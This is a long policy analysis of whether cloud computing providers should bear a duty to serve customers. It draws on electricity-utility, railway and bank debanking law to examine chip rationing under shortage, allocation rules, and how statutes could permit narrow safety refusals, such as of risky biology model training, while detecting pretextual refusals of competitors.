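AWS and Microsoft both said they were preventing harm to people outside their networks, and Microsoft also presented its decision as a matter of principle. The Windsurf case was chiefly about competition, though a shortage of computing power was a second reason. Anthropic refused the Pentagon partly because it feared harm from unreliable weapons and partly because of its own values, which mattered most in its objection to surveillance. A law that allowed refusals for harm but not for competition would handle Windsurf's case easily, but a regulator would have to decide how much of Anthropic's objection to surveillance was about harm.

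These cases cannot show how often refusals do good or harm. They are famous because the customers were prominent or powerful and the people involved spoke publicly. A small business that loses its account by mistake can rarely attract a reporter or afford a lawyer, so the cases may understate how common wrongful refusals are. They may also understate how common useful refusals are, because when a provider turns away a criminal who then gives up, there is no victim and usually no news story.

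Even in the Parler case, which is unusually well documented, nobody knows whether the site's five weeks offline prevented any violence. Some users may have calmed down, while others may have moved to channels that were harder for police to watch.

All four customers already had service when the dispute began, so the cases provide little evidence about applicants whom providers reject at the start. None involved a provider stopping someone from training a dangerous AI model, which is the refusal that safety advocates most want to protect. Better evidence would require providers to report how many applicants and existing customers they refuse, why, how many they later reinstate, and where the others go. An independent reviewer would also need to examine a random sample of those decisions, because a provider would count a mistaken safety refusal as a success in its own statistics.

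## Who is served when capacity runs short?

Anthropic cut off Windsurf partly because it was short of computing power. A provider with no spare machines must turn someone away whatever the law says. What a duty to serve achieves therefore depends on who decides how much capacity exists and who gets it in a shortage. Electricity regulators have long dealt with both decisions, and they are now revising their rules because of the growth of data centres.

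### The electric utility's bargain

Energy Central's *Is “obligation to serve” an obstacle to fair electric markets?* explains that an electric utility must serve everyone in its territory, including customers who are inconvenient or unprofitable. The utility must also plan ahead, so it cannot wait until a growing town's lines are full and then turn new residents away.

In return, the utility gets a monopoly and a regulated profit. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) explains that approved prices cover a utility's operating costs and give it a chance to earn a fixed return on what it builds. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a substation and its regulator allows a 9% return. Customers' bills in the first year will then include about $9 million of profit, plus part of the substation's cost.

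Cloud companies have no such bargain. If Amazon builds a data centre that stands half empty, its shareholders bear the loss, and it cannot spread the cost over households that have no other supplier. Supporters of a duty to serve can reply that the largest providers already earn high returns without a guarantee. That is a good answer if the duty covers only machines a provider already has, but it is less convincing if a regulator could order a company to build more and leave its shareholders to pay for any mistake.

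A duty to serve can help some customers even if providers have no duty to build. Innkeepers had to accept travelers but did not have to add bedrooms. The web forum needs only a few servers, and a large provider frees up many every day as other customers leave, so the provider could rarely claim to have no room. The rival AI developer would gain much less. A hyperscaler could build too little for outsiders, or commit its chips years ahead to customers it prefers, and then truthfully say that none are available. The duty would give the developer only a claim to a fair share of whatever the provider had chosen to build.

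### Data centres as electricity customers

Hyperscalers benefit from a utility's duty to serve when they buy electricity. Some of their new sites would draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of a typical American nuclear plant. The economist Severin Borenstein, quoted in Energy Central, says that one such facility can add more demand than all the other growth a utility expects, and that its cancellation can completely change the utility's plans. If a utility with 500,000 other customers spent $1 billion on equipment for a data centre that never opened, each of those customers would owe $2,000 before interest.

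Forecasts of demand are unreliable. According to Martin and Peskoe, one consultancy expected in January 2024 that data centres in the United States would need 16 more gigawatts of power by 2030. By the end of the year, some experts expected 65. Analysts can count a project more than once because its developer may ask several utilities to serve it.

PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of backup generating capacity. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that after local utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts. A duty to build for the first forecast could have made customers pay for more than ten times the capacity they needed.

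### Paying for what you reserve

Many regulators have kept the obligation to serve but moved more of the financial risk to data centres. They often shift this risk through a large-load tariff, a set of published prices and conditions for very big customers.

In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved minimum payment terms for new data centres served by AEP Ohio, one of the state's main electricity companies. A new data centre larger than 25 megawatts must pay each month for at least 85% of the power it has reserved, even if it uses less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including four years for the site to build up to full use. A data centre that reserved 200 megawatts and used only 80 would pay for 170.

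According to PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026), an Idaho law that took effect in July 2026 requires any new load above 50 megawatts to have an individual contract approved by the state commission. The contract must pass a "no harm" test, and the customer must fund its share of the power plants and lines that serve it. In early 2026, 27 states had bills pending on large loads.

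Martin and Peskoe doubt that contracts of this kind reliably protect other customers. They reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings on data centres and found that utilities often ask to keep the terms confidential. It is also hard to tell which customer caused a cost, because many share the same grid. Martin and Peskoe recommend standard tariffs, which outsiders can compare.

Requiring applicants to commit to years of payments would protect a cloud company that had to build GPU capacity for them. But a large developer could make that commitment much more easily than a biology start-up, which might have a right to service that it could not afford to use.

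### Waiting, or accepting interruptions

Regulators can also make large customers wait until there is enough power, or let them connect sooner if they agree that their power may be cut off. Both methods have led to disputes at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states.

In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centres beside power plants. Duane Morris' *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services To Accommodate Data Centers* (2025) explains that a customer can reserve a fixed amount of power from the grid, and PJM does not have to supply more. A customer can also choose "non-firm" service, which PJM does not have to provide when the grid has no spare capacity.

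PJM's independent market monitor wanted large loads to wait in a queue, so it asked FERC to declare that PJM could refuse them until it had enough generation and transmission to serve them reliably. Consumer advocates from Delaware and four other states supported the request. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, opposed "rationing" connections and wanted faster construction instead. FERC rejected the complaint on March 23, 2026, because the monitor had not shown that the law required PJM to have this power, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

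PJM's board preferred to connect large customers but cut their power during shortages unless they brought new generating capacity. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. The decision left the question of cutting off data centres largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

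On June 18, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. The orders themselves did not change any tariff (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

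Cloud companies already sell interruptible "spot" servers, which are cheap because the provider can take them back at short notice. They suit a training run that regularly saves its progress, but not a hospital's patient records. A duty to serve could let providers offer new applicants spot capacity when they had nothing else. The duty would have to limit interruptions, or a provider could accept a rival as a customer and then interrupt its work at will.

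### Evidence of a chip shortage

On a call with investors in January 2026, Microsoft gave the clearest public account of how a hyperscaler rations chips. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said demand for Azure still exceeded supply, and that Microsoft allocates GPUs first to its own applications, such as its Copilot assistants, and then to research and development. Azure's customers get "the remainder". She said Azure's growth would have been above 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came into service in the previous two quarters.

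Hood also said that customers had already contracted for many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, for most of the chips' useful lives. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the value of Microsoft's outstanding contracts. A new applicant therefore waits behind both Microsoft's own products and customers with long contracts.

The shortage affected ordinary servers as well as GPUs. In October 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) carried a report that Microsoft lacked capacity in data centres full of ordinary servers. Computer Weekly reports that customers complained that Azure's UK South region was full. One person it quotes suggests that GPUs may be using power and cooling that ordinary servers need. A provider could therefore refuse the web forum for lack of capacity too, although the forum could probably use servers in another region.

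Hood had a reason to stress scarcity, because investors were worried about Azure's growth and a chip shortage would reassure them more than weak demand. But her account does not make Microsoft's treatment of Azure customers look good, and it fits other evidence. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he felt better the day after turning down some business, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. None of this shows that Microsoft refused a particular rival to protect its own products, or that other providers set the same priorities.

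Nadella defended that order on the January call, saying that Microsoft did not want to maximise just one of its businesses and that its research also used computing power. This policy is sensible for a company free to choose its customers, but it would be the main thing a regulator had to examine under a nondiscrimination rule.

### Dividing 100,000 chips

Suppose a large cloud provider has 100,000 identical chips available. Its own AI division wants 60,000, a large outside developer wants 60,000, and a smaller one wants 30,000. Together they want 150,000, so if the provider treated all three requests equally, it could meet two-thirds of each.

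The next table compares that result with the results under other rules. In the auction example, the AI division bids $5 per chip per hour, the large outsider $4 and the small outsider $3.

| Rule | Provider's AI division | Large outsider | Small outsider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | Rewards inflated requests |
| AI division first, then equal proportions | 60,000 | about 26,700 | about 13,300 | Outsiders bear the whole shortage |
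| Equal numbers, up to what each wants | 35,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 | Rewards a customer who applies under several names |
| Auction | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 | The division pays its own parent company |
| First come, with the division first and the small outsider last | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 | Rewards advance knowledge |
| First come, with the division last | 10,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | Rewards early, speculative requests |

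If every customer receives the same proportion of its request, a customer can easily gain by asking for more than it needs. If the large outsider asked for 120,000 chips, it would receive about 57,000, nearly everything it really wanted. The AI division's share would fall to about 28,600 and the small outsider's to about 14,300. A regulator could base shares on past use instead, but then a newcomer would get nothing.

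An auction gives chips to whoever will pay most, but the AI division's payment stays within the group. The group's real cost is the rent it gives up from outsiders, who want 90,000 chips between them and receive only 40,000. At the small outsider's bid of $3 per chip per hour, the rent lost on the other 50,000 chips over 60 days is $216 million. A hyperscaler might accept this cost to release its own model before a competitor's.

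First-come rules are simpler to check because a regulator can compare the time of each application. They work badly if the cloud company's own AI division learns before anyone else that a cluster is about to open. AI developers would also have a reason to request chips they might never need, as data centre developers do with electricity. A deposit would discourage this, though it would burden small outside developers more.

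The number of chips is also an incomplete measure of fairness, because a developer cares when its training run finishes. Suppose each of the three needs its full request for 60 days, and the work speeds up in proportion to the number of chips. If each gets the same share of its request, all three finish on day 90. If the AI division gets its full request first, it finishes on day 60. The outsiders can then share the entire cluster and still finish on day 90, so the division's priority does not delay them.

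This result depends on the AI division giving up its chips on day 60. If it starts another project and keeps its priority, both outsiders need 135 days. Temporary priority for a provider's own projects could therefore do much less harm than priority the provider can keep renewing. Even temporary priority might cost the outsiders some time, because real training runs cannot always expand to use every chip that becomes free.

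### When "no capacity" is a refusal

In this example, the outsiders together want 90,000 chips and the hyperscaler has 100,000, so there is no shortage until its own AI division asks for a share. If the hyperscaler reserves 60,000 chips for the division, it can truthfully tell the large outsider that it cannot supply 60,000, but only because it chose to serve its own division instead.

American railways faced a similar problem when coal cars were scarce. The Illinois Central divided its cars among mines according to their capacity. But it did not count the cars it sent to collect fuel for its own locomotives, so a mine that sold coal to the railway could receive more than its usual share. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered the railway to count those cars, and the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so in 1910. A cloud regulator could likewise count the chips used by a hyperscaler's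 own divisions when judging whether the company had divided its chips fairly. Ramzanali's sample bill would go further and ban providers from favouring their affiliates in a shortage.

A provider can also refuse a customer indirectly, by imposing a long wait or a low GPU limit, or by offering chips scattered over several regions when the customer needs them connected. To tell these tactics from a real shortage, a regulator would need dated records of every large request and what the applicant received, including requests from the provider's own divisions. If the provider told a rival in March that it was full, then accepted a similar customer in April, it would have to explain why.

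Such rules could discourage hyperscalers from building clusters for their own research. One compromise would require each provider to announce how many chips it will rent out in the coming quarter. It could not withdraw them after learning who had applied, and its own divisions would have to compete for them on the same terms as everyone else. A provider could still announce a very low number. Preventing that would require a duty to build, and a legislature would then have to decide whether shareholders, applicants or taxpayers should pay for chips that nobody rented.

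## Can a duty to serve leave room for safety refusals?

When a provider has spare chips, whether it must rent them to an applicant depends on the rule that governs refusals. Four rules cover most of the positions in the debate:

1. Full private discretion. The provider may refuse anyone for any reason that other law does not forbid, which is roughly the position in the United States today.
2. A ban on anticompetitive refusals. The provider may not refuse a customer to protect its own products, but it may refuse for any other reason.
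3. A duty to serve with listed exceptions. The provider must accept every applicant unless an exception in the law applies.
4. A duty to serve all lawful uses. The provider must accept everyone whose use is legal, however dangerous it thinks the use is.

The third rule is closest to the historical law on carriers and utilities. Sitaraman argues that recent state social media laws leave much less room for reasonable exclusions than that law did, which puts them nearer the fourth rule.

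The results under the third rule depend on its list of grounds for refusal. Suppose the list contains non-payment, damage to the service, evidence that users are organising violence, failure to pass an identity check, and a serious risk of mass harm. Suppose also that all four applicants can pay and the provider has room for them.

| Applicant | Full discretion | Ban on anticompetitive refusals | Duty with exceptions | Duty for all lawful uses |
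|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI developer | May refuse | Contested: depends on the provider's motive | Contested: depends on the danger of the planned model | Must accept |
| Extreme web forum | May refuse | May refuse | Contested: depends on how the forum handles violence | Contested: depends on which country's law counts |
| Biology start-up | May refuse | Contested: may refuse, unless the provider's group also designs drugs | Contested: depends on what counts as a serious risk | Must accept |
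| Unidentified customer | May refuse | May refuse | Contested: depends on what the customer wants to rent | Contested: depends on whether the provider may ask for a name |

A hyperscaler that refuses to serve the rival developer may have two motives, as Anthropic did when it cut off Windsurf. A ban on anticompetitive refusals therefore needs a test for mixed motives, and a sensible one is whether the provider would have refused the same project from a company that did not compete with it. Under the third rule, the hyperscaler could say that the rival's next model poses a serious risk of mass harm. Even if that is true, a provider should not be able to use the exception if it takes the same risk in its own research or rents GPUs to a partner that does.

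The third rule protects the forum from a provider that dislikes its politics. Every large forum contains some threats, however, so one violent post cannot trigger the exception. The decision has to depend on what the owner does after a warning. The fourth rule is difficult to apply across borders. Holocaust denial is legal in the United States and a crime in Germany, and a large cloud provider has data centres in both. A legislature could require the provider to host the forum on American servers while letting it block German visitors.

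A ban on anticompetitive refusals helps the biology start-up only if it can claim to be a competitor, for instance because the provider's parent company also owns a drug design business. The start-up's case under the third rule is the hardest in the table, and most of the design choices below concern it.

The third rule could treat an unidentified customer differently depending on the product. A provider might have to accept a prepaid, anonymous customer who wants one small server for a website, but not one who wants GPUs. Hackers also rent small servers for attacks, so the provider would still need to limit what an anonymous server can send. Under the fourth rule, anonymity is lawful, but American sanctions law can penalise a provider that unknowingly serves a listed person. Any workable version of the duty would therefore have to allow identity checks so that providers could protect themselves.

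A name does not always identify the owner, either. The US Treasury decided to permanently exempt American businesses from disclosing their true owners to the government. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, reports that this eliminated a database banks had hoped to use to check customers. Cloud companies would also have to check customers without it.

### Lawful but dangerous work

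All four rules would let the provider refuse the start-up's work if it were illegal, and few safety advocates would want a refusal if it were plainly harmless. The disagreement is about work that is legal today but might contribute to a disaster. The fourth rule handles such work well only if legislators have already banned whatever is too dangerous to allow.

They had not done so by December 2026. American law reaches dangerous AI work in four main ways:

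- It punishes harmful acts. Developing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a federal crime, as is conspiring to do so, and other statutes cover hacking and support for terrorism. These crimes generally require knowledge or intent, and the start-up wants to make medicines.
- It controls dangerous materials. Laboratories that hold certain pathogens must register with the government, but a company that only trains a model on genetic sequences holds no pathogen.
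- It restricts particular customers, through sanctions and the November 2026 chip rule.
- It makes some developers disclose their precautions. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The start-up's model might need about 10^23, a thousandth of that amount.

No federal statute generally requires a developer to get approval before training a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, but a model that only designs proteins would probably not count as general-purpose.

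Under the fourth rule, a provider would have to keep renting GPUs to the start-up even after learning that it was training on the genomes of dangerous viruses and had no plan to test the result. A legislature could close this gap by requiring a licence for such training. The third and fourth rules would then lead to the same outcome for an unlicensed start-up. But a new technique could create another gap the following year, and the fourth rule would require the provider to serve customers using it until the legislature changed the law.

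### Banks are under pressure from both sides

Banking is the closest working example, because the law makes banks screen their customers while officials press them not to drop lawful ones. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to crimes connected with weak money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Two years later, a federal regulator criticised TD and eight other large banks for policies that may have shut out lawful customers.

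President Trump signed an executive order on fair banking on August 7, 2025. Its text, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavours for political reasons. Under the order, banks should instead rely on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". The order told regulators to look for banks with such debanking policies and punish them where existing law allowed, but it gave customers no new right to sue.

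Applied to the cloud, this standard would protect the forum from being refused service for its opinions. A provider could still refuse the biology start-up after examining its project and finding specific dangers, but a blanket ban on biology companies would be hard to defend as an individual assessment.

The rules that followed restrict regulators more than banks. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, adopted a joint rule. Their officials may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk, which is broadly the risk that public disapproval will hurt it, or push a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views. But the rule, which took effect on June 9, "does not compel or restrict any actions by financial institutions" (Federal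 Register, 2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February (Federal Reserve, *Following earlier actions to remove reputation risk from its supervision of banks*, 2026).

Banks therefore still have no general duty to serve under federal law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised to act against discriminatory debanking, but Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that doing so could test the limits of its authority. Legislators who want cloud companies to have a duty to serve would avoid that problem by writing it into a statute.

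### Evidence on wrongful refusals and on risk

In October 2026, the OCC reported that all nine banks it reviewed had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have limited customers' access because of their beliefs or lawful business. Restricted industries included coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026).

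Brown (2026) describes several of the cases in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*. PNC refused a credit line to a media company after employees objected to its owners' conservative views. Capital One declined to serve abortion rights organisations as well as a gun rights group, so the refusals affected groups on both the left and the right.

The head of the OCC called the evidence "irrefutable", but the agency could not measure how common such refusals were or what they cost customers. In its preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) said it was searching nearly 100,000 complaints for potential instances, so that figure is not a count of wrongful refusals. In some cases, it is also unclear whether politics decided the outcome. TD staff raised concerns about the views of an anti-immigration group that wanted a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it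 did not qualify for the programme.

The review therefore shows that political refusals happened at large banks, but not how often. It also warrants caution because the president ordered it after accusing banks of such refusals. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reports that experts saw political motives behind the review.

Regulators have better evidence on whether monitoring reputation risk kept banks safe. The OCC had long rated banks on this risk. According to the Federal Register, after the agency accounted for its main ratings of banks' condition, the reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail. Formal warnings that mentioned reputation risk did not predict failures either. Some commenters on the rule replied that damaged reputations had brought down several banks in spring 2023. The agencies answered that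 the public had lost confidence in those banks' finances, and that their definition of reputation risk excludes that kind of loss. This definition makes their conclusion easier to reach, but it is the right one for deciding whether a bank should drop an unpopular customer.

This is a good reason not to make public anger an exception to a cloud company's duty to serve. One commenter warned of an "economic heckler's veto", in which a powerful customer or investor pressures a bank to drop someone else, and cloud companies have large customers and investors too. The banking evidence is of little use for the biology start-up, however, because it concerns banks' survival and not harm to the public. A pathogen designed on rented GPUs might do enormous harm without bankrupting the cloud company.

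### Who writes the exceptions?

Cloud providers understand their own services best, but a large provider that wrote the safety exceptions to a duty to serve could design them to exclude competitors. A legislature has more legitimacy but acts slowly. An expert agency can revise the list of exceptions within months, but a new administration can use the same power to reward its political allies.

A statute could name the kinds of harm that justify a refusal, such as mass casualties or attacks on essential services. The agency would then specify which activities create a serious risk of those harms, and each provider would publish how it applies the agency's rules.

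The statute has to be specific, because officials can abuse a vague ground for refusal as easily as companies can. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation now admit that they could not explain how banks should measure reputation risk, and that their supervision sometimes reflected employees' personal views. An exception for "irresponsible AI development" would be similarly vague. An exception for training models on the genomes of listed viruses without approved safeguards would leave officials much less room to punish a company they disliked.

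Changes of government create another problem. The OCC issued a regulation on fair access to banking in the last weeks of Trump's first term, and the Biden administration put it on hold, according to Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025). Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* warns that banks may later face consequences from the same regulators for following today's requirements. A cloud law could prevent this by protecting any provider that followed the exceptions in force at the time.

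### Who has to prove the danger?

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rule that the Biden administration paused would have required the largest banks to justify refusing a customer by showing that the customer had failed numerical, impartial risk standards set in advance. That requirement is reasonable for loans because banks have records of millions of borrowers. Nobody has comparable records of what happens after biology companies train new models, so applying the same requirement to cloud companies would rule out nearly every safety refusal.

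Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. That standard is also too strict here, because it would make a provider serve a customer despite a 40% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a wrongful refusal would cost the start-up $5 million, and a pathogen designed with its model would do $50 billion of damage. If refusing would prevent the disaster, the expected benefit of refusing exceeds the cost whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 10,000.

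A provider cannot reliably tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from a chance of 1 in a million. If the law let providers refuse a customer over any small chance of enormous harm, they could refuse almost any biology company.

It would be better to make the provider prove facts that an outsider can check, such as what data the start-up is using and whether it has arranged a safety test. The agency would decide beforehand which combinations of facts justify a refusal. Once the provider had proved one of those combinations, the start-up would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, since it knows its own project far better than the provider does. A provider refusing a competitor should carry the whole burden of proof, because it has an obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

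This arrangement is hard to apply in practice because an IaaS provider usually cannot see what data a customer is using to train a model. The law could let providers ask every customer above a certain size, or in a listed field of research, to declare its data and safeguards. A provider could then refuse a customer that lied or would not answer, without having to judge the pandemic risk of its work.

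### May the provider suspend first and justify later?

Making a provider wait for a hearing could defeat the purpose of a safety exception, because the customer might finish training a model and copy it elsewhere first. So a provider should be able to suspend service at once when it has specific evidence of serious and irreversible harm. The ordinary rule of giving notice first would still apply to an unpaid bill or an offensive website.

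Under one possible procedure, the provider would pause the suspect program, save the customer's data and training progress, and leave unrelated services running. It would send its evidence to the agency within a day. An independent reviewer would then decide within ten days whether the suspension may continue. If the reviewer missed that deadline, service would resume unless the agency had ordered a short extension and taken responsibility for it.

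An applicant needs less protection than an existing customer, because a ten-day wait before a project starts does less damage than an interruption halfway through. The same deadline should still apply to both, because without one a provider could avoid its duty by leaving an application under review until the applicant gave up.

The customer also needs to know enough to respond. US law bars a bank from telling a customer that it has reported a suspicious transaction, so if the bank then closes the account, the customer may never learn why. Cloud companies would also have some reason for secrecy, at least about biological dangers. The reviewer could see everything, and the customer could get a summary that identifies the conduct at issue but leaves out hazardous details.

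Sometimes the safest course is to keep serving a suspicious customer. Law enforcement can ask a bank in writing to leave a suspicious account open so that investigators can watch it, and federal law protects a bank that complies. An agency might ask a cloud company to let a suspected hacker keep a server for a few days. Such a delay would be a poor idea for a training run that was close to producing a dangerous model.

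### Protection for honest mistakes

If a provider refused a start-up and the start-up lost $5 million as a result, the triple damages in Ramzanali's sample cloud bill would make the award $15 million. The provider might therefore accept the start-up despite good evidence of danger. If the law instead punished providers only for accepting dangerous customers, they would refuse too many customers. JPMorgan Chase told Brown that years of regulatory scrutiny had made banks too cautious.

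A good-faith shield should therefore cover both mistaken refusals and mistaken acceptances. It would protect a provider from damages if the provider followed the procedure and honestly believed its evidence, even if the reviewer later disagreed, or if it accepted a customer after making the required checks. The reviewer should still be able to order the provider to restore or end service. The start-up would get its GPUs back, but it would bear the cost of the delay unless the state compensated it.

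Airline law similarly protects companies that report suspected threats to the government, unless they know the report is false or recklessly disregard the truth. In *Air Wisconsin Airlines v. Hoeper* (2014), an airline had warned officials that a pilot who had just failed a test might be armed and was mentally unstable. The Supreme Court ruled for the airline because the warning, though imprecisely worded, was not materially false. A cloud provider with the same protection could report an alarming training run without checking every detail, but it would lose that protection if it invented evidence against a competitor.

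### How to detect a pretext

A provider can use exceptions to a duty to serve as excuses to refuse customers for other reasons. Banking has the same problem. The OCC accepts that money-laundering rules can justify turning a customer away but warns that banks may also use them as a "pretext".

The banking cases suggest two ways to detect refusals that use safety as a pretext. JPMorgan repeatedly declined services to a conservative retailer, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to the retailer's politics. A cloud law should therefore make providers record their reasons at the time of the decision, in a log that staff cannot edit afterwards. Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the risks it had cited had barely changed. A regulator could search the logs for similar reversals.

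A regulator could also test a provider by sending it pairs of applications that differ in only one respect, as American fair-housing groups do to detect discrimination by landlords. Suppose it sent 200 pairs from invented web forums, one conservative and one progressive in each pair, with identical traffic and moderation rules. If the provider accepted 180 of one kind and 130 of the other, it would have to explain the difference.

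This would not work for large training clusters, because few companies rent them and a provider would investigate an unknown applicant closely. For these clusters, the regulator would have to compare the refusal with what the provider allowed its own AI division and its partners to do.

Evidence of bad motives does not always prove that the stated reason for a refusal is a pretext. TD's staff disliked the anti-immigration group's views, but the group could not have received the loan anyway. Regulators should ask whether the provider would have made the same decision about a similar customer it liked. If they find a hostile email, they should look harder at the refusal, but the email alone should not settle the case.

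### Objections to the compromise

The third rule can therefore accommodate safety refusals, but people on both sides have serious reasons to distrust it.

Supporters of a duty to serve can object that the exceptions will gradually nullify it. Almost any advanced AI project could contribute to some disaster, so the people who decide what counts as a serious risk can decide who develops AI. The agency might list the methods of small developers and leave out those of large companies with better lobbyists. An administration might use the exceptions against companies that had criticised it, much as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had punished Anthropic. On this view, any danger grave enough to justify a refusal warrants a law that binds everyone, including hyperscalers that train their own models.

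That objection is persuasive for risks that legislators already understand. If training on certain viral genomes is too dangerous without safeguards, the law should forbid it in private data centres as well as rented ones. The objection is less persuasive for a newly discovered danger that needs a response before legislators can act. Narrow exceptions, automatic expiry dates and access to a court would reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of abuse.

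Safety advocates can object that a list of permitted grounds for refusal only covers dangers already foreseen. The worst misuse of a new technology may not be on the list, and a provider with strong suspicions would then have to serve the customer anyway. Even where an exception applied, refusing would mean paperwork, a review and possibly a lawsuit on top of the lost revenue, so many companies would accept the customer. An unrestricted right to refuse at least lets a cautious employee turn a customer away without first proving a case.

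A temporary emergency exception would solve part of this problem. It could let a provider refuse an unlisted use for 30 days if it gave the agency specific evidence of possible mass harm, and the agency could then add the use to the list. If the agency did nothing, the provider would have to restore service on day 31, even if it was right about the danger.
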